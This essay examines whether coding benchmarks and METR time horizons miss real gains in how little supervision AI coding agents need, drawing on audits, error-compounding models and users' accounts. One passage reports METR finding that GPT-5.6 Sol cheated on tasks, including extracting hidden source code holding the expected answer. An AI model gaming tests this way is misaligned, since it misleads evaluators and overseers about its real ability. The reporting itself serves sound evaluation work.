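# Can we track improvements in AI models that benchmarks miss, such as needing less supervision?

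## The claim that recent models improved in ways benchmarks do not show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare AI models. Most of the tasks have been exam questions, mathematics problems and programming exercises, because a program can check the answers easily and consistently. Companies publish the scores when they release a model, and much of the public argument about how fast AI is progressing relies on them.

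Many programmers now use models as agents, which work in a loop with tools, editing files and running commands, until they reach a goal or stop. The software that supplies the tools, context and permissions is called a harness. A person still has to tell the agent what to do, watch it, correct it and review its work. The time and attention this takes is the supervision burden, and a model that reduced it would be valuable even if it solved no more test problems than its predecessor. In late 2025, some users claimed that recent models had reduced this burden and that benchmarks did not show it.

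### Two observations from November 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 a few days later. Shortly afterwards, Martin Alderson, in *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?*, described two changes in his own work that he thought amounted to a leap.

One improvement was in visual design. The web pages and prototypes he got from earlier models looked plain, were full of emojis, and were much the same whatever the project. Gemini 3 Pro's pages mostly looked good to him, and they matched a company's existing branding if he supplied a screenshot and the site's style file. He noted that he is not a professional designer.

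Alderson also found that Opus 4.5 needed less supervision. At first he noticed no difference from Anthropic's earlier Sonnet 4.5, but after more use in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, he realised that he had stopped interrupting the model. He could go for an hour or more without having to correct a serious wrong turn, such as the agent installing a web framework nobody had asked for. He had Opus 4.5 build analyses and dashboards on a large database, work on which he would have had to "babysit" Sonnet 4.5. When he reviewed the results, they worked about 95% of the time. He estimated that an agent could now run for what felt like five times as long before going badly wrong.

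These are one user's impressions. Alderson does not report giving both models the same tasks, and he estimated the factor of five by feel. The programmer Simon Willison, who tried Opus 4.5, was much less sure that he could tell it from its predecessor. But Alderson also made a claim about measurement that other people can check. He knew of no benchmark that tested design taste, and he expected that most or all benchmarks ignored the need for babysitting, since they run the model in isolation and mark each task as passed or failed. His own work with the model was a back-and-forth of planning, watching and interrupting. For design, he suggested having a panel of designers rank screenshots of the models' output. Leaderboards based on people's votes come fairly close to that. Whether he was right about supervision depends on what the standard coding tests record.

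### What a coding benchmark records

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its problems from the history of twelve open-source Python projects. For each problem, someone had reported a fault or requested a feature (an "issue"), and a developer later submitted a code change that resolved it.

The model receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository (the project's code) from before the fix. It investigates, edits files and submits a patch (a set of changes). The evaluator then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group failed on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group passed on the old code and should still pass, which guards against breaking something else. The model's score is the percentage of problems for which every test passes.

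Nobody supervises the model while it works. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, documents its set-up in *SWE-bench Verified*. The model takes one action at a time, sees the output and continues until it submits a solution or reaches its text limit. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the later project history so that the model cannot look up the human solution.

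The result for each problem is a single yes or no. A model that goes straight to the fault gets the same credit as one that rewrites half the project, undoes the changes and then fixes the fault, even though a user watching the second would have stepped in early. The readability of the patch does not count either. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed agents' code by hand, it found patches that passed the hidden tests but that the projects could not have used without changes.

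### What a time horizon measures

METR also produces the best-known measure of how much an agent can do alone. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It runs the agent six times on each task, then fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

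P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), so if β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

METR's measure differs from Alderson's hour. Alderson meant the clock time between one serious correction and the next, with a person watching. METR measures the difficulty of a task that the agent finishes without help, expressed as the time a human would need to do it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an uninterrupted hour of agent work might correspond to several hours of human work, or to very little if the agent was going in circles.

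A time horizon partly reflects how much supervision an agent needs, since it depends on how often the agent succeeds without any. But it doesn't measure how much help the failed runs needed. A run that one sentence from a user would have rescued counts the same as a hopeless one. The average also doesn't show which tasks the agent can reliably do alone. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, that agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew in advance which tasks it would reliably complete could supervise far less than the 50% figure suggests.

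### How a real gain can go missing

There are at least four ways a benchmark can miss an improvement that users notice. It may not measure the quality that improved, which is Alderson's complaint. It may be saturated, with the best models scoring so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Its tasks or tests may be faulty. Or its scale may make a large practical change look small, as when slightly lower error rates compound over a long task.

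The recent history of SWE-bench shows that saturation and faults in a benchmark are hard to tell apart from outside. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard figure in model announcements. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That could have meant that models were improving slowly or that the benchmark left little room for higher scores.

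OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the problem's description. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In other cases, the tests covered more than the model had been asked to do. For example, one description mentions a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

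The 59.4% of 138 problems with faults comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score roughly 84%, so a score of 80.9% left a much better model almost no room to score higher.

Scores could also rise because models remembered the answers. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks, presumably because the public projects had been in the training data. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had identified as almost impossible. Those problems account for about six points, as much as the best score had gained in six months. The score alone doesn't show whether that gain came from memory.

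OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. SWE-bench Pro did not look saturated, because the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and researchers had classed 200 of the tasks as broken, and human engineers had classed 249 that way. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken overall.

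A model can pass a broken task. If about 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80.3%, at least ten points of its score come from broken tasks. Some have tests that check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. A user would find the omission and have to send the agent back, so the score would overstate the model's ability and hide the supervision it needed. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people read these benchmarks, but I find its audits more credible than I would a complaint about a rival's score, because it was retracting its own advice and had published evidence of contamination in its own model.

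The harness can also change a score. When Epoch AI upgraded its software for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Epoch AI still labelled the benchmark "Flawed" on its page in November.

METR's time horizons have a similar problem. In January METR (2026) raised the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and removed or changed others that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. By February METR (2026) was calling the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". Few of its tasks are too hard for the best models, so estimates of those models' time horizons depend heavily on a handful of results and on choices in the analysis. For example, in March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite.

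In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated 50% horizon depended on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

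| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate for this one model is more than twenty times the lowest. The interval in the middle row is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement, so it relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge the model.

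The strict rule seems the most sensible of the three for tracking supervision, since somebody has to check the work of a model that takes forbidden shortcuts. But 11.3 hours is a poor guide to how much checking the model would need.

### New tests in late 2026

Evaluators have since changed what they test. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical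 arguments. Models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle tasks that take a person about a work week, though that figure is third-hand.

Developers' announcements have moved in the same direction. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) lists results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, on multi-step professional assignments and a test of financial analysis. The reported 62.5% on the financial test is the share of questions the model got right on all five attempts. A user deciding whether to check every answer would learn more from this figure than from an average, although the numbers are OpenAI's own.

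Some critics worry that benchmarks overstate what models can do, the opposite of Alderson's concern. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks and so exaggerates what models can do in practice. He points to AI companies' internal data, such as OpenAI's estimate in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October.

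These complaints can all be true at once. A benchmark can overstate how well a model does real work and still understate how much that model improved on the last one. Naam also argues that real-world progress has been slower than forecasts based on the charts imply. That is harder to reconcile with a large improvement that benchmarks missed, but his comparison covers research tasks at OpenAI from June to October 2026, so it doesn't test what Alderson noticed in November 2025.

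### Supervision needed, given and imposed

Even a perfect record of how often people interrupt their agents would leave an ambiguity, because the word "supervision" covers three things.

The supervision a model needs is the minimum human help required for it to finish a given task to a given standard in a given harness. If this falls while the task, standard and harness stay the same, the model has improved. The supervision people choose to give also depends on the people themselves, since a nervous beginner may interrupt an agent that was doing fine and a busy expert may approve a mistake. The supervision a product imposes depends on its settings. A harness may require approval before each command, or it may have a mode that lets the agent run without approval. Alderson calls this "yolo mode" and says he does not just leave his agents in it.

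Suppose an agent makes four serious mistakes in an afternoon. Its user catches three of them, interrupts twice more for no good reason and clicks through five approval requests, so the log shows ten stops. By the next week the user trusts the agent, has switched off the approval requests and no longer watches. The log now shows no stops. Anyone who looked only at the log would conclude that the model had become much better, even though the agent may still be making four serious mistakes in an afternoon.

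Alderson's uninterrupted hour shows only how much supervision he gave Opus 4.5, since a user can leave any model alone for an hour. His remark that the work held up on review about 95% of the time is better evidence that the model needed less supervision. But he doesn't say how many reviews the 95% is based on, and he gives no matching figure for Sonnet 4.5.

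## How a small gain in reliability can remove much of the supervision

Alderson guessed that an agent could now run about five times as long before going badly wrong. Even a decent test might miss this improvement, because an agent works through many steps in a row, and over a long run a tiny change in the error rate per step makes a large difference.

### The arithmetic of long runs

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never undoes a mistake. It then completes n steps without an error with probability p^n.

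The average number of steps up to and including the first error, E, follows from a short argument. The agent always takes at least one step. With probability p that step is fine, and the agent is then in the same position as at the start, with another E steps to go on average. So E = 1 + pE, which gives

E = 1 / (1 − p)

Compare an agent that gets 99% of steps right with one that gets 99.8% right.

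| Length of the run | Chance of no error, p = 0.99 | Chance of no error, p = 0.998 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 step | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 steps | 90.4% | 98.0% |
| 100 steps | 36.6% | 81.9% |
| 500 steps | 0.7% | 36.7% |

The first agent makes its first error at step 100 on average, and the second at step 500. On a benchmark of ten-step tasks, the second agent scores less than eight percentage points higher. On 100-step tasks the gap would be 45 points, which is one reason to make tests longer.

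The ten-step test does show the difference in its failure rate, which falls from 9.6% to 2.0%, nearly a factor of five. But faulty tasks hide this. If 16% of the tasks are impossible to pass, roughly the share that OpenAI's audit implied for SWE-bench Verified, the two agents fail 24% and 18% of the time, and a reader would not guess from those rates that one agent gets five times as far as the other before failing.

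Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find the longest task that a model completes with a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The two agents can complete runs of about 69 and 346 steps with a 50% chance of success. The paper argues that scores on short tasks can flatten out while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing exponentially.

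### What happened when models had to keep going

Real models might not behave like this, so Sinha and colleagues built a task that is easy at every step and hard only because it is long. They gave the model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each round the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It didn't need to plan or recall anything from training.

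This test covered seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and all but the two smallest were nearly perfect in the first round. But by round 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. If the risk of a mistake were the same in every round, its accuracy would be at most about 95.5% per round, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first round. The researchers measured accuracy in each round and found that it did fall as the task went on.

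The two likely causes were the growing length of the text and the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate them, the researchers replaced each model's past answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at round 100. With a fully correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed nearly perfect. Their accuracy dropped as the share of errors rose, and larger size did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect "self-conditioning".

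The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that training on whether the final answer is right may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. Removing the models' earlier reasoning from the history may also have contributed.

In a final test, reasoning models received many words at once, and the score was the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula above, the results for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet correspond to accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step. GPT-5 managed five times as many steps as Claude 4 Sonnet, but a test of single steps would need tens of thousands of questions to tell the two models apart.

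This is good evidence that small differences per step can become large over a long run. It's weaker evidence about software work, where there are many ways to do a job and an agent can fix its mistakes. The paper says that doing well on its task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, and its main measure gives no credit for a repaired mistake.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found a similar pattern in METR's data, using each minute of human working time as the step. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every such minute, then on a task that takes a person time t it succeeds with probability

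P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment the hazard rate, and with a constant hazard rate h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. This answers a puzzle about time horizons, which is why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

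If Ord's model held, halving the hazard would double the time horizon at every success rate, so we could use METR's 50% horizon to track how fast the horizons at higher success rates were growing. The 80% horizon would always be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant hazard predicts.

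Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. In this distribution the chance of success is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the timescale and k determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if k = 1 and falls if k is lower. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans.

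This matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while k = 0.6 gives about 30 seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and its 99% horizons are about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord concluded that these horizons are "deeply uncertain", but someone deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work needs an estimate of this kind.

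Supervisors can't conclude from a falling hazard in the data that an agent becomes safer as it works through a task. Suppose the hazard is constant in every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half eight hours. The agent will complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. Extrapolating from the first figure with a single constant hazard would predict only 6% for the second. The hazard appears to fall because the results combine two kinds of task, even though it stays constant within each task.

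Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) worked out the general case in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* and showed that a β below 1 in METR's curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays level or rises during a task.

Zhao used repeated runs to try to determine whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task. If it rises, the pair of short runs should do better, because neither reaches the second hour. The short runs did better for the five strongest models in METR's older data release. The same was true of most of the strongest models in the newer release, but the result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people. The analysis also rests on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and AI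 assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao checked the proofs. The results are therefore only weak evidence that agents get less reliable during long tasks.

The time people need for a task is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks for AI models and compared it with the time people need. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

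An agent's error rate also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that time horizons on visual computer-use tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than those on software tasks. An agent that writes code well may make errors far more often when it has to click through the resulting web page.

### Errors that cluster, spread or get repaired

Users respond to the errors they meet, and an agent's accuracy per step doesn't determine how many of those there are.

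Errors may come in clusters. Imagine two agents that both get 99% of their steps right. One makes errors at even intervals, so its user has to intervene once every 100 steps. The other misunderstands something once every 500 steps and then makes five errors in a row, which its user can correct with one message. The second user intervenes a fifth as often. Anyone counting interventions would see a large improvement from the first agent to the second, even though their accuracy per step is the same.

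Errors can also recur from one run to the next. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. When a failure recurs, telling the agent to try again rarely helps, and the user has to explain what is wrong. Tests that run each task several times can distinguish recurring failures from bad luck.

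An agent that repairs its own errors also needs less help. If it fixes a share r of them before anyone has to step in, the average distance between errors that reach the user is

1 / ((1 − p)(1 − r))

With p = 0.99 and no repairs, the user meets an error every 100 steps. If the agent repairs 80% of its errors, the user meets one every 500 steps, the same as if p rose to 0.998. There is some evidence that agents have improved in this way. METR's researchers read samples of failed runs for the 2025 paper and found that the newer model adapted to its mistakes much better than a 2023 version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed.

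The opposite happens if one error makes the next more likely, as in the running-total experiment. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps until it makes a mistake, and on 5% while that mistake remains uncorrected. Over 500 unsupervised steps, it will make about 21 errors. If someone corrects each error immediately, and this brings the rate back to 1%, it will make about five. The average number of steps to the first error is the same in both cases, so that number alone would be a poor guide to how long the agent can safely run unsupervised.

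*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that a single error can persist through a long task. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed 400 records one after another and numbered each line it wrote. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added ten to one number in the model's own past output. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected itself. When Serval put a reminder of the correct count before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct numbering within two steps.

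A program with the right answer supplied the reminder every time, so the experiment doesn't show that one correction from a user would have been enough. Users also have reason to be careful about what they add, because inserting a block of irrelevant text before every record made the numbering fail in all 20 runs. The model was small and wasn't using its reasoning mode, so current agents may well be more reliable. But the experiment shows why the harness matters, since software that keeps reminding the agent of the correct state can save a person from having to notice that the agent has lost track of it.

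### The full cost of supervision

Interventions are only one part of the human work. The supervision burden of a task is a sum:

burden = specifying + (interventions × time for each) + reviewing + expected cost of missed errors

Suppose a task takes five minutes to specify and 30 to review, and the user steps in five times for three minutes each. Ignoring missed errors for now, that is 50 minutes of human time. If a better model needs three interventions, the number of interventions falls by 40%, but human time falls by only 12%, to 44 minutes. Even an agent that needed no interventions would still take 35 minutes of the user's time. Halving the review time would save as much as removing all five interventions.

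When an AI company reports fewer interventions, the count may be correct, but people may still spend only modestly less time on supervision, particularly if the agent now produces more code for someone to read.

Review time can also drop suddenly. Suppose a serious error takes five hours to fix if it slips through, and a 30-minute review catches every such error while it can still be fixed quickly. If the agent leaves a serious error in 12% of its tasks, skipping the review adds an average of 36 minutes of repair work per task, so the review is worth doing. If the rate falls to 8%, skipping it adds 24 minutes, and a user who knows this has good reason to stop reviewing.

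With three interventions per task, a gain of four percentage points in reliability cuts that user's supervision time by about two thirds, from 44 minutes to 14. The burden falls by only six minutes, from 44 to 38, because 24 of the 30 minutes saved on supervision are spent later on repairs.

The user could also be wrong about the error rate. If it's still 12%, a timer would show the same 14 minutes, but the burden would have gone up to 50. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to follow the work after the user accepts it and count the errors that turn up.

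### How many agents one person can run

Robotics researchers faced a version of this problem in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to control several robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, the time a person can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. They called the work of getting it going again interaction effort, which for most purposes is the time the person spends interacting with the robot, including time spent thinking.

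If a robot needs a person for the interaction time and then runs alone for the neglect time, the number of robots that person can keep going is

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

With five minutes of interaction and ten of neglect, the fan-out is 3. If the neglect time rises to 50 minutes, the fan-out is 11. A driver, who can't look away from the road, has a fan-out of 1. The formula shows why a longer uninterrupted run could feel like a leap to a programmer who could previously do little besides watch one agent and can now start several, or do something else.

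Olsen and Goodrich describe two ways to measure neglect time, which correspond to the supervision a model needs and the supervision people choose to give. The first is to give the robot a random starting place and goal, leave it alone and time how long it keeps making progress. This measures the robot's performance on that kind of task. The second is to watch people use the robot and time how long after each instruction they give another or performance drops too low. This captures problems the robot doesn't detect, such as heading quickly into a dead end, but it also depends on trust, because people who distrust a robot step in sooner.

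Interaction time is harder to observe, since a person staring at a screen may be planning the next instruction or daydreaming. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving the operator a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and measuring how much of it gets done. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure how long the robots stay active and how many the person can handle, then calculate the interaction time from those. Either method would work for coding agents and would detect attention that a count of messages misses.

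A long neglect time isn't always an improvement. Slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, and the same would be true of a coding agent. A long neglect time can also depend on elaborate instructions from the user. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that works independently for long periods once the user has described the world to it in formal logic. Similarly, a coding agent might run for two hours only because a developer first spent an hour writing a detailed specification.

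A fan-out of 11 also requires the person to work without breaks or other tasks, because eleven agents at five minutes each fill the whole 55-minute cycle. The agents must need help one at a time, or some will sit idle. And the person must be able to switch between them instantly. Olsen and Goodrich thought that getting back into a robot's situation after looking away was probably the main limit on fan-out, and that it would take more effort as the number of robots grew. If this adds five minutes to each visit, the fan-out drops from 11 to 6.

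Time spent reviewing the agent's work lowers the fan-out further. If a person needs one minute to check every five minutes of work, a 50-minute run requires ten minutes of review as well as five minutes of interaction, and the fan-out is 4.3. Longer runs raise it only slightly, because they produce more work to check. Even if the agent never needs another correction, the fan-out stays below 6.

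## What users' own comparisons of models can show

Most people who say a new model needs less supervision are comparing it with their memory of an old one. Simon Willison, who reviews new models on his blog, accidentally came closer to a direct comparison when his access to Opus 4.5 ran out partway through a job.

### A weekend with Opus 4.5 and an evening without it

In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) describes using a preview of the model in Claude Code the weekend before its release. He was preparing a new version of the software library sqlite-utils, and Opus 4.5 did most of the work on several large refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The work added 2,022 lines and removed 1,173 across 39 files in two days. When the preview expired with a few issues still open, Willison went back to Sonnet 4.5 and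 kept working at the same pace.

He concluded that ordinary programming was a worse way of telling the two models apart than he had expected, not that they were equally good. That seems right, because both models could do what he asked, so any advantage would have been in how much help they needed, and he doesn't report counting that. Sonnet 4.5 also took over near the end, with Opus 4.5's code to build on, and the remaining issues may have been easier.

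Benchmarks didn't help him either, because he couldn't tell what a lead of a few percentage points would mean for his own work. He asked AI companies to publish examples of tasks that their previous model failed and their new one passes. Such examples would be more useful to a programmer than another benchmark score, but a company could choose one lucky success from many attempts, so it would also have to report how often each model succeeded.

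### Willison's change of mind

Six weeks later, on January 4, Willison (2026) called Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 an "inflection point". He thought the models had improved only incrementally, but enough to make many much harder coding problems solvable. In April, Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, said that code from earlier models had mostly worked but he had needed to watch it very closely, whereas the agent now almost always did what he told it to do. In May, Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, said that coding agents had gone from "often-work to mostly-work" in November, though this took a little while to become clear.

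The biggest known change between his two judgements is the work he gave the models. In November he was reorganising an existing library. In December he had GPT-5.2 translate an HTML parser from Python to JavaScript, which took 4.5 hours, and over the holidays he started "wildly ambitious projects", including a JavaScript interpreter written in Python. If Sonnet 4.5 could handle the reorganising but not the harder projects, both judgements could be correct. This is plausible because errors compound over long runs.

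But Willison doesn't report giving the harder projects to Sonnet 4.5, which would have tested this. He had also used a different harness, OpenAI's Codex CLI, for the HTML parser. His accounts also differ on the models. In January he named GPT-5.2 alongside Opus 4.5, in April he named GPT-5.1, and his May list of the models that took the lead in November omits GPT-5.2. The discrepancy is minor, but it suggests that he was describing a few months in which models, harnesses and his own habits all changed.

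Willison collected similar reports from other programmers. Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, wrote that Claude Code had suddenly got much better in November. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy dated the change to December and said that coding agents "basically didn't work" before then. Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic, thought that Opus 4.5 and its successors were an order of magnitude better than models released only months earlier.

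I think these reports, especially the ones from sceptics, are good evidence that something improved, but much weaker evidence of how much or why. Willison collected them under a tag for posts about the inflection point, so we wouldn't expect them to include people who noticed no change. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, credits Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness", so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model itself. The reports also may not be independent. The reviewer in Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* gives OpenAI's model a slight edge for coding but admits that much of this verdict comes from reading other people's work.

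### When scores rise and the work doesn't get easier

Some users have had the opposite complaint. ZeroPath, a start-up founded in 2024, uses AI models to search large codebases for security holes. In its first months it switched from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its tool made fewer basic mistakes and described vulnerabilities better. But in spring 2025 one of its founders complained that almost nothing released since then had helped. The next two versions of Sonnet brought small gains. OpenAI's reasoning models scored higher on public benchmarks but brought no significant gain on ZeroPath's internal tests or in its developers' ability to find new bugs. Founders of other AI start-ups had told this founder much the same.

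Part of the trouble was that the models kept reporting harmless flaws as "potential" problems, even after ZeroPath explained that its customers only wanted to hear about flaws attackers could exploit. Someone then has to sift through the reports. A benchmark can miss this extra supervision, and in this case the need for it had barely fallen. The harness may have been part of the cause, though. An engineer working on the same kind of product had seen a similar pattern, but couldn't tell whether OpenAI's models were worse at the job or needed different prompts.

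The complaint predates Opus 4.5, so it doesn't contradict what Willison and the others noticed later. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke gives reasons to distrust quick verdicts, favorable or unfavorable. GPT-5 was poorly received at launch, but three months later he preferred a version of it for agentic coding. He thinks benchmarks overstate what models can do, because real problems need a great deal of context and companies have a strong financial reason to score well. Trick questions and drawing tests are quick, but they have little to do with real work. Goedecke instead gives an agent a task he is already working on and compares the results. This is slow because he has to understand the problem himself to judge the agent's solution.

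He also suggests that people may stop noticing improvements once a model is better than they are. A weak chess player loses to both a 1980s engine and a modern one, and can't tell which is stronger. I doubt this applies fully to programming, where a user can at least see whether the program runs. But it is a problem for anyone counting interventions, since a user who can't spot an agent's mistakes will also interrupt it less.

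Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* gives an example from 2026 of models clearly improving by one measure but not by another. In the days of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Luu asked coding agents to work out how to build a strong player for a board game, and every direction they proposed was bad. When he tried again with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Fable, all three failed in the same way and had many of the same bad ideas. After 15 to 20 corrections, however, Fable could work effectively in a loop on its own, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could not.

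All of these models would have failed a benchmark that ran them without help. Luu's experience is one of the clearest examples of a model needing less supervision in a way that such a test would miss. It is still one person's account of one project, and he may have become better at correcting agents by the time he tried Fable.

### How chance produces confident opinions

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, some users reported that it was worse than GPT-5.4 because it strayed from the task and overthought problems. Others found that it "just works" where GPT-5.4 had needed guidance. Luu found some support for both views using three small programming tasks. On one, making some code run faster, GPT-5.4 got better results for much less money. On another, writing a program that plays the game Lost Cities, GPT-5.5 was substantially better. So a new model can be worse for one user's work without being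 worse for everyone's.

Results also varied a lot between runs of the same model on the same task. Luu scored the task of speeding up code by how many times faster the code became, so 1.0 meant no change. GPT-5.5's scores at a high effort setting had a standard deviation of 0.075 between runs. The best and worst GPT set-ups he tested had average scores of 1.055 and 0.986, only 0.069 apart. If scores are roughly normally distributed and both set-ups vary as much as GPT-5.5 did, the worse one would score higher about a quarter of the time when each is run once.

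Luu had started these tests to check a prompt called "caveman mode", which makes a model write tersely to save money. On the task of speeding up code with GPT-5.5, the measured reduction in average cost was 48% after one run with the prompt and one without, 69% after two of each, and 26% after 50 of each. Someone who stopped after two of each could have used real data to report a saving more than two and a half times the 50-run figure.

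### How many sessions a fair comparison takes

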